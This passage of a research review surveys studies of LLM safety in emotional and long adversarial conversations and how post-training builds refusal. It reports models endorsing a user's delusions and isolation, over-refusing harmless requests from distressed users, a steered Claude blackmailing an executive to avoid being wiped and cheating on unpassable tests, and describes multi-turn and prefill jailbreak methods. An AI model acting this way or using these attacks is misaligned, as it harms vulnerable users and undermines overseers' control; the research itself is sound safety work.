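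In one conversation, a user talked with Qwen 3 32B about AI consciousness. Qwen hedged at first, but the user kept rejecting its caution and came to believe they were developing a new theory of AI sentience. The user mentioned that their family was worried. By then Qwen had moved far from the assistant persona, and it assured the user that they were not losing touch with reality and called them a pioneer. When Lu and colleagues replayed the conversation with activation capping, the model was more measured about consciousness and encouraged healthier behaviour.

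In another conversation, a user told Qwen about a traumatic experience that they were afraid to share with anyone else. Qwen promised always to be there, supported the user's plan to withdraw from other people, and missed a possible allusion to suicide. With capping, it still offered comfort but suggested contact with others.

Llama 3.3 70B also began cautiously in the conversation where it endorsed a user's wish to leave the world behind. It first described its role as providing help and information, and only later claimed a special relationship with the user. The capped model suggested that the user also seek out other people, and it identified the later messages as signs of serious distress. Lu and colleagues don't claim the capped replies were the best possible.

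Only capping changed between the original conversations and the replays, so the results support a causal role for the axis. But the replays reused the user's messages word for word, so they can't show how a person would have reacted to better answers. The researchers also designed the conversations to bring out worrying behaviour, so the cases aren't evidence of how often it happens. Lu and colleagues recommend repeating the work with human participants.

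### Distress can also lead to more refusals

A distressed user may also fail to get help with an ordinary question. In *EmoRSS*, Miao, Ma and colleagues (2026) put a first-person statement of distress in front of each of 512 requests from four safety benchmarks, leaving the requests unchanged. Human annotators and GPT-4o checked a sample to confirm that the added text did not change the request's purpose or risk. The table gives the results on requests set aside for testing.

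| Model | Harmless, neutral: not answered | Harmless, distressed: not answered | Harmful, neutral: answered | Harmful, distressed: answered |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 18.23% | 21.35% | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen3-8B | 5.73% | 22.92% | 0% | 0.52% |

The percentages for harmless requests all correspond to whole numbers out of 192. If the test had 192 harmless requests, distress led Llama to answer six fewer, which could be chance, and Qwen to answer 33 fewer, which is much less likely to be chance. Miao and colleagues cite earlier work in which stressful text made models comply with more harmful requests, but plain distress did not work as a jailbreak in their own tests.

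In this experiment, "refusal" includes replies that comfort the user but never answer the question, as in the example Miao and colleagues give. Distress moved harmless requests along the refusal direction by a similar amount in both models, 0.16 standard deviations in Llama and 0.21 in Qwen, yet Qwen's behaviour changed far more. When the researchers reversed the average shift within a larger set of refusal features, Qwen's refusal rate fell only from 22.92% to 18.75%. Reversing a shift in random features lowered it to 21.35%. Much of the increase in refusals therefore probably comes from something other than the refusal mechanism they had located, perhaps a habit of comforting people instead of answering them.

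### Emotion inside the model

Researchers have also manipulated emotion directly in the activations. In *Valence-Arousal Subspace in LLMs*, Sun, Yan and colleagues (2026) used two scales from psychology, valence (unpleasant to pleasant) and arousal (calm to agitated). They computed a difference-in-means vector for each of 27 emotions and had the model rate each emotion's name on both scales. They then found the two directions along which the vectors best matched the ratings.

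Steering toward lower arousal raised the refusal rate on XSTest from 8% to 86%, while steering toward higher arousal lowered it on HarmBench, a set of harmful requests, from 87% to 5%. Sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear, rose with arousal. Steering along random directions had no systematic effect. The main results held in Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-14B.

These results seem to conflict with those of Miao and colleagues, which suggest that distress, as an agitated state, should reduce refusals. Perhaps an agitated message does not necessarily produce an agitated reply. Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026), in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, built vectors for 171 emotions in Claude Sonnet 4.5 and measured their activation just before its replies to 12 emotional messages. Messages about loss or threat activated the vectors for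 sadness or fear, but all 12 messages also activated the one for "loving". If Llama and Qwen also prepare a gentle reply to a distressed user, that might be why they refuse more. Neither study tested this.

Sun and colleagues offer a simpler explanation for their results. Words typical of refusal, such as "sorry" and "can't", lie in a different part of the emotional plane from words typical of compliance, such as "sure", so steering makes one group or the other more likely. Two of their measurements fit this explanation. Across 44,728 single words, projections on the arousal direction correlated with human ratings at only 0.23, compared with 0.71 for valence. The strongest steering towards calm lowered the arousal of ordinary text by 0.16 on a five-point scale. The arousal direction may have as much to do with the vocabulary of refusal as with agitation.

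In Claude, the emotion vectors affected other kinds of aligned behaviour. Sofroniew and colleagues used a scenario in which the model believes it is about to be wiped and knows a secret about the executive responsible. When they added the "desperate" vector at 5% of the typical activation length, the model blackmailed the executive in 72% of trials, and when they added "calm" at the same strength, it never did. On coding tasks with tests that no honest solution could pass, the model cheated about 5% of the time when steered strongly against desperation and about 70% of the time when steered equally strongly towards it. The text of the cheating runs often showed no sign of desperation.

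However, adding the "calm", "happy" or "loving" vectors made Claude more sycophantic, and subtracting them made its replies harsher. When a test user believed that their paintings predicted the future, Claude normally disagreed politely, but with the "loving" vector added it encouraged the belief, much as Qwen had encouraged its user's theory. This suggests that warmth could contribute to the problem in such conversations, although Sofroniew and colleagues adjusted the vectors directly rather than relying on a user's emotions to do so.

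### Emotional stories and fixed rules

When a model has explicit rules to apply, emotion makes almost no difference. Chun and Elkins (2026), in *The Paradox of Robustness*, gave eight models nine cases about grade appeals, loans and emergency triage, each with one correct decision. In one case, an applicant with a credit score of 672 wanted to refinance a mortgage, but the rules required 680. The researchers compared three versions of each case:

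- an emotional version, which added a story of hardship and danger in the mortgage case
- a neutral version, which added an irrelevant passage of about the same length
- an evidence version, which changed a relevant fact, such as raising the credit score to 700.

The rate of favourable decisions was 0.1 percentage points lower with the emotional stories than with the neutral passages, with a 95% confidence interval from −1.7 to +1.4. More intense stories did not have a larger effect. Chun and Elkins express the difference as Cohen's $h$, which compares two proportions $p_1$ and $p_2$:

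$$h = 2\arcsin\sqrt{p_1} - 2\arcsin\sqrt{p_2}.$$

The reported effect size is 0.003, which would change an approval rate of 50% by about 0.15 percentage points. Studies of emotional framing in people typically find effect sizes of 0.3 to 0.8, which would raise the same rate to between 65% and 86%. Those studies used other tasks, so the comparison is rough.

The models did respond to some changes in the prompt. They made the correct decision in 82.2% of the evidence versions, and seven of the eight reversed their decisions when the prompt contained a direct order to approve regardless. The main prompts told the models to disregard personal stories, but removing that instruction made little difference.

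This finding is compatible with the drift experiment. Each case was a single, bounded task with a clear threshold, and bounded tasks were among the requests that kept models near the assistant persona. An emotional story may have little influence when the accompanying request leaves little to interpret.

### Guilt and medical advice

*Empathy Is Not What Changed* (Keeman and Keeman, 2026) tested GPT-4o, o4-mini and GPT-5-mini on 14 ten-turn conversations scripted by a clinical psychologist. Each model went through every script five times, and another language model scored the 2,100 replies from 1 to 10 on six aspects of psychological safety.

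In one script, the user tries to get unsafe medical advice through guilt and emotional pressure. The advice-safety score fell sharply at the second turn in all three models. GPT-4o then alternated between failing and recovering, o4-mini's score stayed at 3 to 4 for several turns, and GPT-5-mini recovered sooner.

Scores for keeping appropriate boundaries between an AI and a person followed a different pattern. GPT-4o scored a perfect 10 for the first six turns because it maintained that it was an AI, even as its advice became unsafe. The other two models dropped only to 8, later in the conversation. A monitor that checked only whether a model still presented itself as an AI would have missed the unsafe advice, which was the more serious failure.

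Other aspects of safety also varied separately from one another. When a 17-year-old disclosed self-harm, GPT-4o's score for recognising the crisis fell to 3.6 on the second and third turns, while GPT-5-mini's never fell below 7.8. Yet the three models' average empathy scores across all the scripts were nearly identical, between 8.73 and 8.83. GPT-5-mini was better than GPT-4o at detecting crises overall, but somewhat worse at avoiding unsafe advice.

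The exact scores deserve caution because the researchers had not yet checked the scoring system against clinicians' ratings, and it belongs to a company one of them founded. They also did not test a version of the guilt script without the guilt, so the request for medical advice, rather than the guilt, may explain part of the fall.

### Losing composure

Some models lose the calm tone of an assistant when a user keeps rejecting their answers. In *Gemma Needs Help*, Soligo, Mikulik and Saunders (2026) gave nine models tasks that included number puzzles with no solution, and had a judge model rate the frustration in each reply from 0 to 10. In the eight-turn test, Gemma 3 27B's average rose from 1.5 on the first turn to 5.5 on the last, and over 70% of its conversations reached high frustration (5 or more). For every model outside Google's Gemma and Gemini families, the share of conversations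 that reached high frustration was below 1%.

Gemma's replies ranged from apologies and self-criticism to incoherent outbursts. The rejections in the eight-turn test were neutral requests to try again, so hostility wasn't necessary to produce such replies.

The difference between model families seems to come from post-training. Pretrained versions of Gemma, Qwen and OLMo expressed similar amounts of distress when they continued the same partial replies. Post-training increased distress in Gemma and reduced it in the other two. Soligo and colleagues then trained Gemma on 280 pairs of calm and frustrated replies, which lowered its rate of highly frustrated responses from 35% to 0.3%.

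Training that looks harmless can also make a model lose its composure. Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues (2026), in *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects*, searched for small fine-tuning datasets that would make Qwen3 1.7B act distressed, and found 1,279. One consisted of everyday questions and answers unrelated to distress, but after training on it, the model responded to criticism with repetitive apologies.

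Neither study tested whether a distressed-sounding model is more willing to answer harmful requests. The desperation experiments on Claude give some reason to suspect that such a model might at least be more likely to cheat on tasks it can't complete honestly.

### Developers' own evaluations

Developers of commercial models test similar situations, and their recent results are better than the open-weight case studies would suggest. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) gives scores for GPT-5 before and after an update, each on more than 1,000 difficult conversations. The share of acceptable replies rose from 27% to 92% for mental health emergencies such as psychosis, from 77% to 91% for self-harm and suicide, and from 50% to 97% for emotional reliance on the model. OpenAI estimates that its latest models stayed over 95% reliable in long conversations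 chosen because they were likely to go wrong.

An automated grader produced the before-and-after scores by applying OpenAI's own guidelines. Clinicians who compared the updated model with the older GPT-4o found 39% to 52% fewer undesirable replies, a clear improvement but a smaller one than the automated scores showed. The clinicians agreed with each other only 71% to 77% of the time, so what counts as a good reply is often unsettled.

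In 2025, OpenAI said it needed to strengthen its safeguards in long conversations. In 2026, it still described recognising a risk that becomes clear only over time as a difficult, long-term challenge.

Newer models do not always do better. Anthropic reported some regressions in how Claude Fable 5 handled conversations about suicide and self-harm, and largely addressed them by changing the system prompt in its Claude app. Good behaviour in the app may therefore depend partly on that prompt, which other applications lack, so it helps that Anthropic evaluates such conversations without it. Claude Opus 5 did about as well as its predecessor in multi-turn conversations, although Anthropic found that its replies sometimes gave too much detail when the aim was to reduce harm.

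In outside testing, Common Sense Media (2026), a nonprofit that reviews technology for families, found that Claude offered crisis resources when testers signalled self-harm and held firm when they pushed back or tried to change the subject.

### Which emotional content moves which behaviour?

| Emotional content | What changed | What held |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Personal disclosure over many turns | Position on the Assistant Axis and, in case studies, readiness to question harmful plans | Not measured |
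| Distress stated before a request | Qwen3-8B answered fewer harmless requests | Refusal of harmful requests |
| A hardship story in a rule-based case | Almost nothing | The decision |
| Guilt used to get medical advice | Safety of the advice | GPT-4o's insistence that it is an AI |
| Repeated rejection | Composure of Gemma and Gemini models | Composure of the other models tested |

In these experiments, users' emotions rarely made a model answer a plainly harmful request. The failures occurred when the model had to judge what a person needed, such as disagreement, practical help or a referral to someone qualified. Refusal training may do little to prevent these failures, because a model can endorse a delusion or encourage someone's isolation without answering a request it was trained to refuse.

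## Do models leave aligned behaviour gradually, and do they return?

There are two possible explanations for why a model refuses early in a conversation and complies later. Its behaviour may depend only on the latest message, so that it gets worse only because the messages do. Or the whole conversation may move the model towards a boundary that it eventually crosses. *State-Dependent Safety Failures in Multi-Turn Language Model Interaction* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes the second possibility as a hidden state that changes with every turn and can pass from a refusing region into a compliant one even if no single message is adversarial.

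A chat model normally carries nothing between turns except the conversation, so its "state" is whatever influence the earlier text still has on the next reply.

The two accounts differ most in what should happen when the user stops pressing. Let $y_t$ be the model's distance from its usual behaviour at turn $t$, and $g(m_t)$ the push from the latest message. A simple model of both accounts is

$$y_t = \rho\, y_{t-1} + g(m_t).$$

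With $\rho = 0$, only the latest message counts, so one neutral message returns the model to its starting point. With $\rho = 1$, pushes accumulate, and a neutral message leaves the model where it was. For values in between, each neutral message multiplies the displacement by $\rho$. Three neutral messages reduce a displacement of 10 to 1.25 if $\rho = 0.5$, but only to about 7.3 if $\rho = 0.9$.

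### What the latest message predicts

The best-known evidence for the first account is a regression that Lu and colleagues ran on 15,000 user messages. The latest message explained 53% to 77% of the variation in the model's position on the Assistant Axis, but only about 10% of the variation in its change of position.

Both numbers can be correct at once. Suppose the latest message fully determines the position of each reply, and four messages in a row produce positions of 8, 8, 2 and 2. The changes between replies are then 0, −6 and 0, so the two messages that produce a position of 2 come with different changes. Predicting the change also requires the previous message, which the regression left out.

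The size of the gap is plausible too. Assume that $\rho = 0$, that the latest message explains a share $S$ of the variance in position, that the rest is independent noise, and that the positions called for by successive messages have a correlation of $c$. The share of the variance in the change that the message explains is then

$$R^2_\Delta = \frac{S(1-c)^2}{2S(1-c) + 2(1-S)}.$$

With $S = 0.65$ and unrelated messages, this is about 33%. With a correlation of $c = 0.55$, it falls to 10%. Users tend to stay on a topic, so a correlation that large would not be surprising.

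The 10% figure is evidence against the simplest version of the second account, in which each message moves the model by an amount that depends only on the message's content, because the message should then predict the change well. But the higher figure is weaker evidence for the first account than it looks. Messages in a therapy-like conversation resemble each other and differ from messages about code, so the latest message also indicates what the earlier ones were like. Lu and colleagues acknowledge this dependence. Their regression did not include the model's previous position, so it can't estimate $\rho$.

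### A role-playing model comes back

One of their case studies comes closer to testing what happens when the pressure stops. Qwen 3 32B took on the role of an information broker who helps with insider trading, as instructed in the first message. It answered unethical requests and moved far from the assistant end of the axis.

Its position then depended on what the user asked. Questions about the character's background, which made Qwen invent a life story, moved it further from the assistant's usual range. Ordinary requests for explanations, such as how a hobby trader should do research, moved it back, and after enough of these it returned to that range. The user then asked about getting a fake passport, and Qwen refused in half of the reruns, although it had consistently answered the earlier harmful questions.

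Lu and colleagues see this as an "Assistant attractor", meaning that familiar, helpful tasks draw the model back to its default character. The case partly fits the first account, since the position followed the type of question. But the return was incomplete and took several explanations. Without a persona, the models in this study gave harmful answers to at most 4.5% of harmful questions, so a 50% refusal rate suggests that the original instruction, which was still in the conversation, still had some influence. This is only one conversation, and the passport question may have been easier or harder to refuse than the questions about trading.

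### Does one refusal lead to another?

Simhi, Barez and colleagues (2026), in *Old Habits Die Hard*, directly measured how much a model's behaviour in one turn carries over to the next. They gave Qwen3-8B, GPT-OSS-20B and Llama 3.1 8B sequences of questions from two refusal benchmarks, SORRY-Bench and Do-Not-Answer, ordered so that neighbouring questions had similar meanings. The models refused about 90% of the time after a refusal, compared with 33% on SORRY-Bench and 30% on Do-Not-Answer after a non-refusal.

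Taken at face value, these rates imply that a lapse fades over several turns. If only the previous turn matters, a model that has just answered a SORRY-Bench question has a 33% chance of refusing the next one, a 52% chance of refusing the one after, and a 63% chance of refusing the third. The chance of refusal would eventually level off at 77%. Simhi and colleagues found that the previous turn mattered most, although turns two or three back still had a small effect.

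However, similar questions tend to get similar treatment whatever the model said before. When the researchers shuffled the questions so that neighbours were unrelated, most of the carryover disappeared. They also compared Llama's responses to the same question after a refusal and after a non-refusal. A previous refusal raised the chance of another by 17 percentage points on SORRY-Bench and by 5 on Do-Not-Answer, compared with 57 and 59 points in the main experiment. The comparison is rough because the control used one model and only questions that it had refused on some occasions and not on others. Still, it suggests that the model's previous response affects refusal much less than the raw rates imply, though it does have some effect.

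Simhi and colleagues explain the carryover geometrically. The average activations for refusals and non-refusals were 34 to 67 degrees apart, compared with 6 to 14 degrees for hallucinated and correct answers. Across models and behaviours, wider angles went with stronger carryover (rank correlation 0.78). They call this a "geometric trap", because a model has to rotate its activations further to change its behaviour. But a wide angle is not enough to trap a model, since shuffling the questions mostly removed the carryover while leaving the angles about as wide.

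### Long adversarial conversations

These benchmark questions came from a fixed list, so nobody was putting sustained pressure on the model. In *Evaluating Language Model Safety Across Long Adversarial Conversations*, Salmani and Lewis (2026) used a second copy of the model under test as an adversary and told it to keep pursuing one harmful goal. They tested GPT-OSS-20B, Llama-3.2-3B and Gemma-4-26B-A4B with one request for specialised medical advice and one about building weapons. A safety classifier, Llama Guard 4, labelled each reply safe or unsafe.

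In the shorter experiment, the assistant gave two replies to the opening request, the adversary wrote two follow-ups to each reply, and the conversation kept branching this way until depth 11. Depth counts messages from both sides, so the deepest reply was the assistant's sixth. Each tree contained 2,048 complete conversations, and the researchers built ten trees for every model and request. Because the number of conversations doubles with each message, branching soon requires too much computation, so the longer experiment followed 2,500 unbranched conversations per model and request to depth 101, the assistant's 51st reply.

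| Model | Request | Safe at first reply | Safe at depth 11 | Safe at depth 101 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-OSS-20B | Medical | 90% | 46% | 28% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Medical | 100% | 43% | 22% |
| Gemma-4-26B-A4B | Medical | 85% | 38% | 15% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | Weapons | 100% | 55% | 38% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Weapons | 100% | 61% | 44% |
| Gemma-4-26B-A4B | Weapons | 100% | 52% | 36% |

In one Llama tree that Salmani and Lewis plot for the medical request, safety fell to roughly 45% by depth 11. The decline usually began around depth 3 or 4 and then slowed.

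Salmani and Lewis think the assistant's replies depend on more than the latest message. As the conversation went on, the classifier rated more of the adversary's messages as safe, and the share was near or above 50% for much of the time after depth 30 to 40. If only the latest message mattered, the assistant's replies should have become safer too, but they became less safe. Earlier requests and partial concessions stay in the conversation, and the model may continue in the same way.

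The paper doesn't claim that accumulated context is the only cause of the decline. A message can look safe by itself and still pursue the harmful goal, for example by asking for "the next step". The number of turns, the user's messages and the assistant's replies change together, so the experiment can't separate their effects. The classifier may also judge a reply more harshly when the conversation around it is more adversarial, which would exaggerate the decline.

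These averages also don't show that any one conversation deteriorated gradually. Suppose a refusing model has a 15% chance of giving in at each turn and never recovers. Every conversation would fail suddenly, but the average would fall smoothly, to 44% after five more replies. After 50, it would be almost zero. The measured averages did not fall that far, so some conversations must have returned to safe replies or resisted throughout, but the averages don't show which of these happened.

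### Sudden failures and partial returns

Individual conversations are easier to follow in the medical dialogues of *TAF-MED* (Jamil and Schmitt, 2026). In each of 500 scripts, a user describes a serious illness, says they intend to treat it themselves and asks for help with medication. Two follow-up messages seek the same help in another way, such as by asking what doctors usually prescribe. Jamil and Schmitt tested eight models, including Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. GPT-4o labelled every reply as safe, unsafe (usable guidance) or "leaky" (relevant information short of usable guidance), and its labels matched physicians' labels 94.3% of the time.

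The share of unsafe replies rose from 26.4% at the first turn to 63.0% at the second, then fell to 53.1% at the third. Of the 2,915 conversations that began with a safe reply, 1,789 later became unsafe. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, 96.2% of the conversations that began safely became unsafe, compared with 24.4% for Grok 4.3.

Most of these failures were abrupt. In 1,696 of the 1,789 conversations, the model went directly from a safe reply to an unsafe one, and in the other 93 it gave a leaky reply first. However, three turns leave little room for a gradual decline. The model returned to a safe reply at the third turn in 495 of the 2,521 conversations that were unsafe at the second, although the user had not withdrawn the plan.

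These failures may have happened because earlier turns had too little influence on the models' answers. "What do doctors usually prescribe for this?" is a reasonable question on its own, but Jamil and Schmitt count a direct answer as unsafe because the user has already announced a dangerous plan. A model that treated each follow-up as a new question would fail this test without any drift. Testing the same follow-ups without the first turn would help distinguish this explanation from drift, but the study did not make this comparison.

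### When the attacker drifts

Tests of long conversations also depend on the attacker and the judge, which are usually language models. In *ADVERSA*, Owiredu-Ashley (2026) trained a 70-billion-parameter Llama model as the attacker because an ordinary model often refused to write attacks. GPT-4 had declined about 85% of such requests.

Even the trained attacker was unreliable. In early trials of up to 30 turns, it began to drift from its goal after about 15, and by turns 20 to 30 it was thanking the other model for its thoughtful insights. A model facing such an attacker would appear to recover only because the attack had stopped. Owiredu-Ashley therefore limited the main experiment to ten rounds and told the attacker not to copy the other model's tone. The attacker still refused to write three attacks, all against Gemini 3.1 Pro, which made Gemini look somewhat more resistant than it was.

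The same problem could affect the results of Salmani and Lewis, whose adversary had to persist for 50 messages. Its messages may have become safer because it drifted from its goal. That drift should have made the assistant's replies safer too, so it can't easily explain the decline, though it could have made the decline look smaller.

Judges add another kind of error. ADVERSA used three models to score each reply from 1 (a firm refusal) to 5 (full compliance), and took the median. Their scores agreed on the four successful attacks but often differed between 1 and 2 on refusals. With a single judge, a change from 1 to 2 could look like refusals starting to weaken when it was only a difference in interpretation. In several rounds, relying on one judge would have produced a false alarm or missed a failure.

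The main experiment tested three models, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.2, on five harmful goals. Four of the 15 conversations ended in a successful attack. Three of these attacks succeeded in the first round, and the fourth succeeded in the second, after the attacker presented the request as a security exercise. In the other 11 conversations, scores varied at first and then settled at 1 or 2, so refusals became firmer under pressure.

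This seems to contradict Salmani and Lewis, but the experiments used different models, goals and attackers, and ADVERSA ran each combination only once. ADVERSA also ended each conversation as soon as an attack succeeded, so its later rounds include only conversations in which no attack had yet succeeded. We therefore can't tell from them whether a model returns to refusing after a successful attack.

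### Where conversations settle

Dongre, Rossi and colleagues (2025), in *Drift No More?*, propose that drift grows only until a restoring force balances it. They studied how far three open-weight models strayed from a user's goals, and measured the distance $D_t$ as the KL divergence between each model's next-token probabilities and those of GPT-4.1. The distance fluctuated around a stable level instead of growing without limit. To estimate that level, they fitted

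$$D_{t+1} - D_t = a + b\,D_t,$$

which gives no average change at $D = -a/b$. Restating the goal during the conversation lowered the estimate for Llama 3.1 8B from 20.4 to 17.6.

They interpret a negative $b$ as a restoring force. In the earlier notation, $b = \rho - 1$, so a negative value means only that carryover is incomplete. Even a model with no carryover would have $b = -1$, because an unusual reply is normally followed by a more typical one. The result is evidence against runaway drift from a user's goals, but it doesn't show whether a model regains its ability to refuse.

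Conversations between models also settle into patterns. An *attractor* is a set of states that a system approaches from many starting points and returns to after a disturbance. Ko and Geiping (2026), in *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations*, looked for attractors in 20-turn debates on 20 controversial topics, some between two copies of the same model and others between different models. They converted each reply into a vector with a text-embedding model and subtracted the average vector for its topic. The vectors therefore represent the text of the replies, not the activations inside the models.

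When a model debated a copy of itself, the conversations started in a shared region and moved towards one characteristic of that model. Ko and Geiping support this with a separation score that was above 1 for every model. If $W_A$ and $W_B$ are the spreads of two models' final replies and $\mu_A$ and $\mu_B$ their centres, the score for model $A$ and its nearest neighbour $B$ works out as

$$\frac{W_A + W_B + \|\mu_A - \mu_B\|^2}{W_A}.$$

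This score can never be below 1, and two completely overlapping groups with equal spreads would score 2. Four of the eight models compared scored below 2, so the score is not good evidence of separate regions. The repeated runs are more convincing because conversations with different random seeds ended in similar places. Models also still separated when the researchers assigned them no side in the debate.

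Pairing different models brought their final replies 23.6% closer together on average, but the influence was often unequal. Claude Haiku moved about 27% of the way towards the regions where its partners usually end up, while GPT-4.1 nano moved 67%. Claude Haiku's partners also picked up its habit of commenting on the conversation, much as ADVERSA's attacker picked up the politeness of its target model.

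Ko and Geiping recall an earlier example, the "spiritual bliss" state that Anthropic found in 2025 when it let two copies of Claude Opus 4 talk to each other. In more than 90% of those conversations, the copies moved from philosophy to mutual gratitude and finally to exchanges of symbols.

Neither pattern is necessarily harmful, and Ko and Geiping measured style and opinions, not refusal. They tested whether conversations settle, but not whether a settled conversation returns after being disturbed, which an attractor also requires. Where a conversation settles seems to depend on who is taking part. Practical questions drew Qwen towards the assistant persona, but two models with no practical task can settle somewhere very different.

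### Drift in long coding sessions

If drift builds up turn by turn, it should be easy to find in coding sessions, which can run for thousands of steps. *ContextEcho* uses 57 real sessions from 29 donors. At selected points, the researchers copied the session so far, asked the model an unrelated question and discarded the copy so the question could not affect later measurements. They compared the answer with one given after meaningless filler of the same length and structure. For example, one Claude model said it had no preferences when asked for its favourite programming language after filler, but chose Python after a real session.

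A judge scored each answer from 0 to 3 for how closely it matched the usual assistant manner. The comparison used one Claude Code session and covered 23 models, 17 of which differed from their filler score by at least 0.30 points. Claude Haiku 4.5 drifted by 0.83 on average, and Claude Opus 4.1 hardly drifted at all. In a later extension, Claude Opus 5 drifted by 1.20, while GPT-6's drift was close to zero.

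Across all 57 sessions, the drift was already present at the first checkpoint, a tenth of the way through, and then declined slightly. Shuffled sessions and sessions from unrelated projects produced similar shifts, so the exact sequence of events mattered little. Coding tools sometimes *compact* a long session by replacing earlier text with a summary. This did not restore the persona, and the average gap changed by only −0.03 points over 169 compactions. These results are more consistent with a model quickly adopting the manner of the text in its context than with one moving steadily towards a boundary.

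The size of the effect is less certain. The main judge's scores showed an average gap of 0.165 points across the 57 sessions, but scores from judges in other model families differed even on the direction of the gap. The ranking of models was more stable.

The researchers also tried to reverse the drift with a reminder of about 78 tokens. One part told the model that it was an AI without aesthetic preferences, and the other showed it how to answer with a single command and no commentary. The reminder brought scores on the coding-related questions close to the maximum for nearly every model. But one of those questions was the one about a favourite programming language, so part of the improvement may be the model repeating what it had just read.

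A better test used four strict output formats that the reminder had not demonstrated. The reminder raised compliance with them by 8.1 percentage points, but a placebo exchange with the same structure but no mention of the persona worked just as well, so the benefit doesn't seem to depend on restoring the assistant's identity. A short, orderly exchange just before the request may be enough to change the model's manner, as the first account predicts.

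## How do different post-training methods build refusal?

A model under pressure in a conversation has only the refusal behaviour that its training produced. Developers can train refusal in several ways, and two models that refuse the same requests may do so through different internal computations.

### What each method rewards

Let $x$ be a harmful request, $y^+$ a refusal and $y^-$ a harmful answer. SFT raises the probability that the model $\pi$ gives to each token of the refusal:

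$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}} = -\sum_t \log \pi\big(y^+_t \mid x, y^+_{<t}\big).$$

Reasoning-augmented SFT (reasoning SFT) uses the same loss but puts a passage of reasoning before the refusal, so the model also learns to write out why the request is harmful.

ORPO adds a term that compares the two responses. If $p$ is the model's average probability per token for a response, the odds of that response are $p/(1-p)$, and the loss is

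$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{ORPO}} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}} - \lambda \log \sigma\!\left(\log \frac{\mathrm{odds}(y^+)}{\mathrm{odds}(y^-)}\right), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

Suppose $p$ is 0.5 for both responses. The odds are equal, and the comparison term (before weighting by $\lambda$) is $-\log 0.5 \approx 0.69$. Raising the refusal's $p$ to 0.8 makes the odds ratio 4 and lowers the term to 0.22. Lowering the harmful answer's $p$ to 0.2 instead has the same effect on this term, whereas the SFT loss does not depend on the harmful answer.

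DPO also compares the two responses, but relative to the starting model $\pi_0$:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\!\left(\beta\left[\log\frac{\pi(y^+ \mid x)}{\pi_0(y^+ \mid x)} - \log\frac{\pi(y^- \mid x)}{\pi_0(y^- \mid x)}\right]\right).$$

It rewards a change in the model's preference, and $\beta$ controls how closely the model stays tied to $\pi_0$.

None of these losses constrains activations directly, so any internal change that produces the right probabilities scores equally well. A model could learn to refuse by recognising harm or by reacting to certain words. The loss still affects which solution training finds, because it determines which tokens the model learns from and whether training includes responses it should avoid.

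### The first few tokens

One easy way for post-training to build refusal is to change only how replies begin. In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) gave models 330 harmful instructions. Llama 2 7B Chat began its replies with "I cannot" or "I apologize" 96.1% of the time. The researchers also made base models, which had no safety training, begin their replies with "I apologize, but I cannot". This reduced the rate of harmful answers from 68.6% to 2.1% in Llama 2 7B and from 85.4% to 1.0% in Gemma 7B. Both models had evidently learned how to continue a refusal during pretraining, so safety training only needed to supply the opening.

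Qi and colleagues compared the next-token probabilities of base and chat models at each position in a harmful answer. The probabilities differed most over the first few tokens and much less afterwards, a pattern they call *shallow safety alignment*. When a reply already began with part of a harmful answer, the chat models often continued it, and their rate of harmful answers rose from near zero to over 50% as the opening grew longer.

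SFT and RLHF both give a model little practice at refusing after it has begun a harmful answer. People who write example responses for SFT don't start a harmful answer and then refuse halfway through. In RLHF, the model learns only from its own responses, and once it reliably opens with a refusal, it almost never produces a harmful opening to recover from. Qi and colleagues therefore trained models on replies that begin harmfully and then turn into refusals, which often made the models more robust.

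Later work suggests that this shallowness affects models' outputs more than their internal representations. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) inserts the tokens that normally open an assistant's turn partway through a reply. Activations at those tokens separate harmful from harmless replies more clearly as the reply gets longer. This fits *HARC*'s finding that the harmfulness and refusal signals can return while a model is still giving a harmful answer.

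### Separating safe from unsafe inputs

In *What Makes and Breaks Safety Fine-tuning?*, Jain, Lubana and colleagues (2024) studied how safety training changes the way a model processes requests. They built an artificial language in which each request combines a task with an object, like "design" with "bicycle" or "bomb". Often neither part is harmful alone, so the model has to consider the combination. They trained small transformers with SFT, DPO and unlearning (which lowers the probability of unwanted responses). They then repeated some of the measurements on Llama 2 7B and Llama 3 8B.

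One study measured how much farther each request's activation was from the average unsafe activation than from the average safe one. After safety training, safe and unsafe requests formed separate clusters, especially in deeper layers. DPO and unlearning separated them further than SFT did. In the study's artificial setup, one direction came to account for nearly 62% of the variance among unsafe requests, compared with 12% among safe ones.

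Safety training changed an MLP's weights in a way that mainly affected unsafe requests, and the change added output mostly in directions that the original weights could barely produce. Suppose a layer originally maps every request to $(a, 0)$, and safety training adds $2u$ to the second coordinate, where $u$ is the layer's measure of how unsafe the request is. A safe request with $u = 0$ stays at (3, 0), while an unsafe one with $u = 0.9$ moves to (3, 1.8). A jailbreak that reduces $u$ to 0.1 ends up at (3, 0.2), close to the safe request. Jain and colleagues found that successful jailbreaks likewise produced activations resembling those of safe requests.

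Multiplying the weight change by more than 1 made the SFT model more resistant to jailbreaks while preserving its performance on safe requests. This supports a causal role for the change.

This explanation now looks incomplete, because later studies found jailbreaks that lower the refusal signal while the harmfulness signal stays high, so not every successful attack makes a request look safe. The artificial language may also exaggerate how neat the separation is, since every refusal in it is the same "null" token.

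### Three methods on three models

Nguyen, Dras and Naseem (2026), in *Beyond Shallow Alignment*, made the most direct comparison of training methods. They trained the base versions of Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-9B and Qwen3-8B with SFT, reasoning SFT and ORPO. They tested each model on 2,000 adversarial requests from WildJailbreak, 420 requests from StrongREJECT (60 for each of seven types of prompt, including plain requests) and 250 harmless XSTest prompts. They used Llama Guard 3 to judge harm and counted refusals by searching for stock phrases.

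| Model and training | WildJailbreak: attack success | StrongREJECT: attack success | XSTest: over-refusal |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
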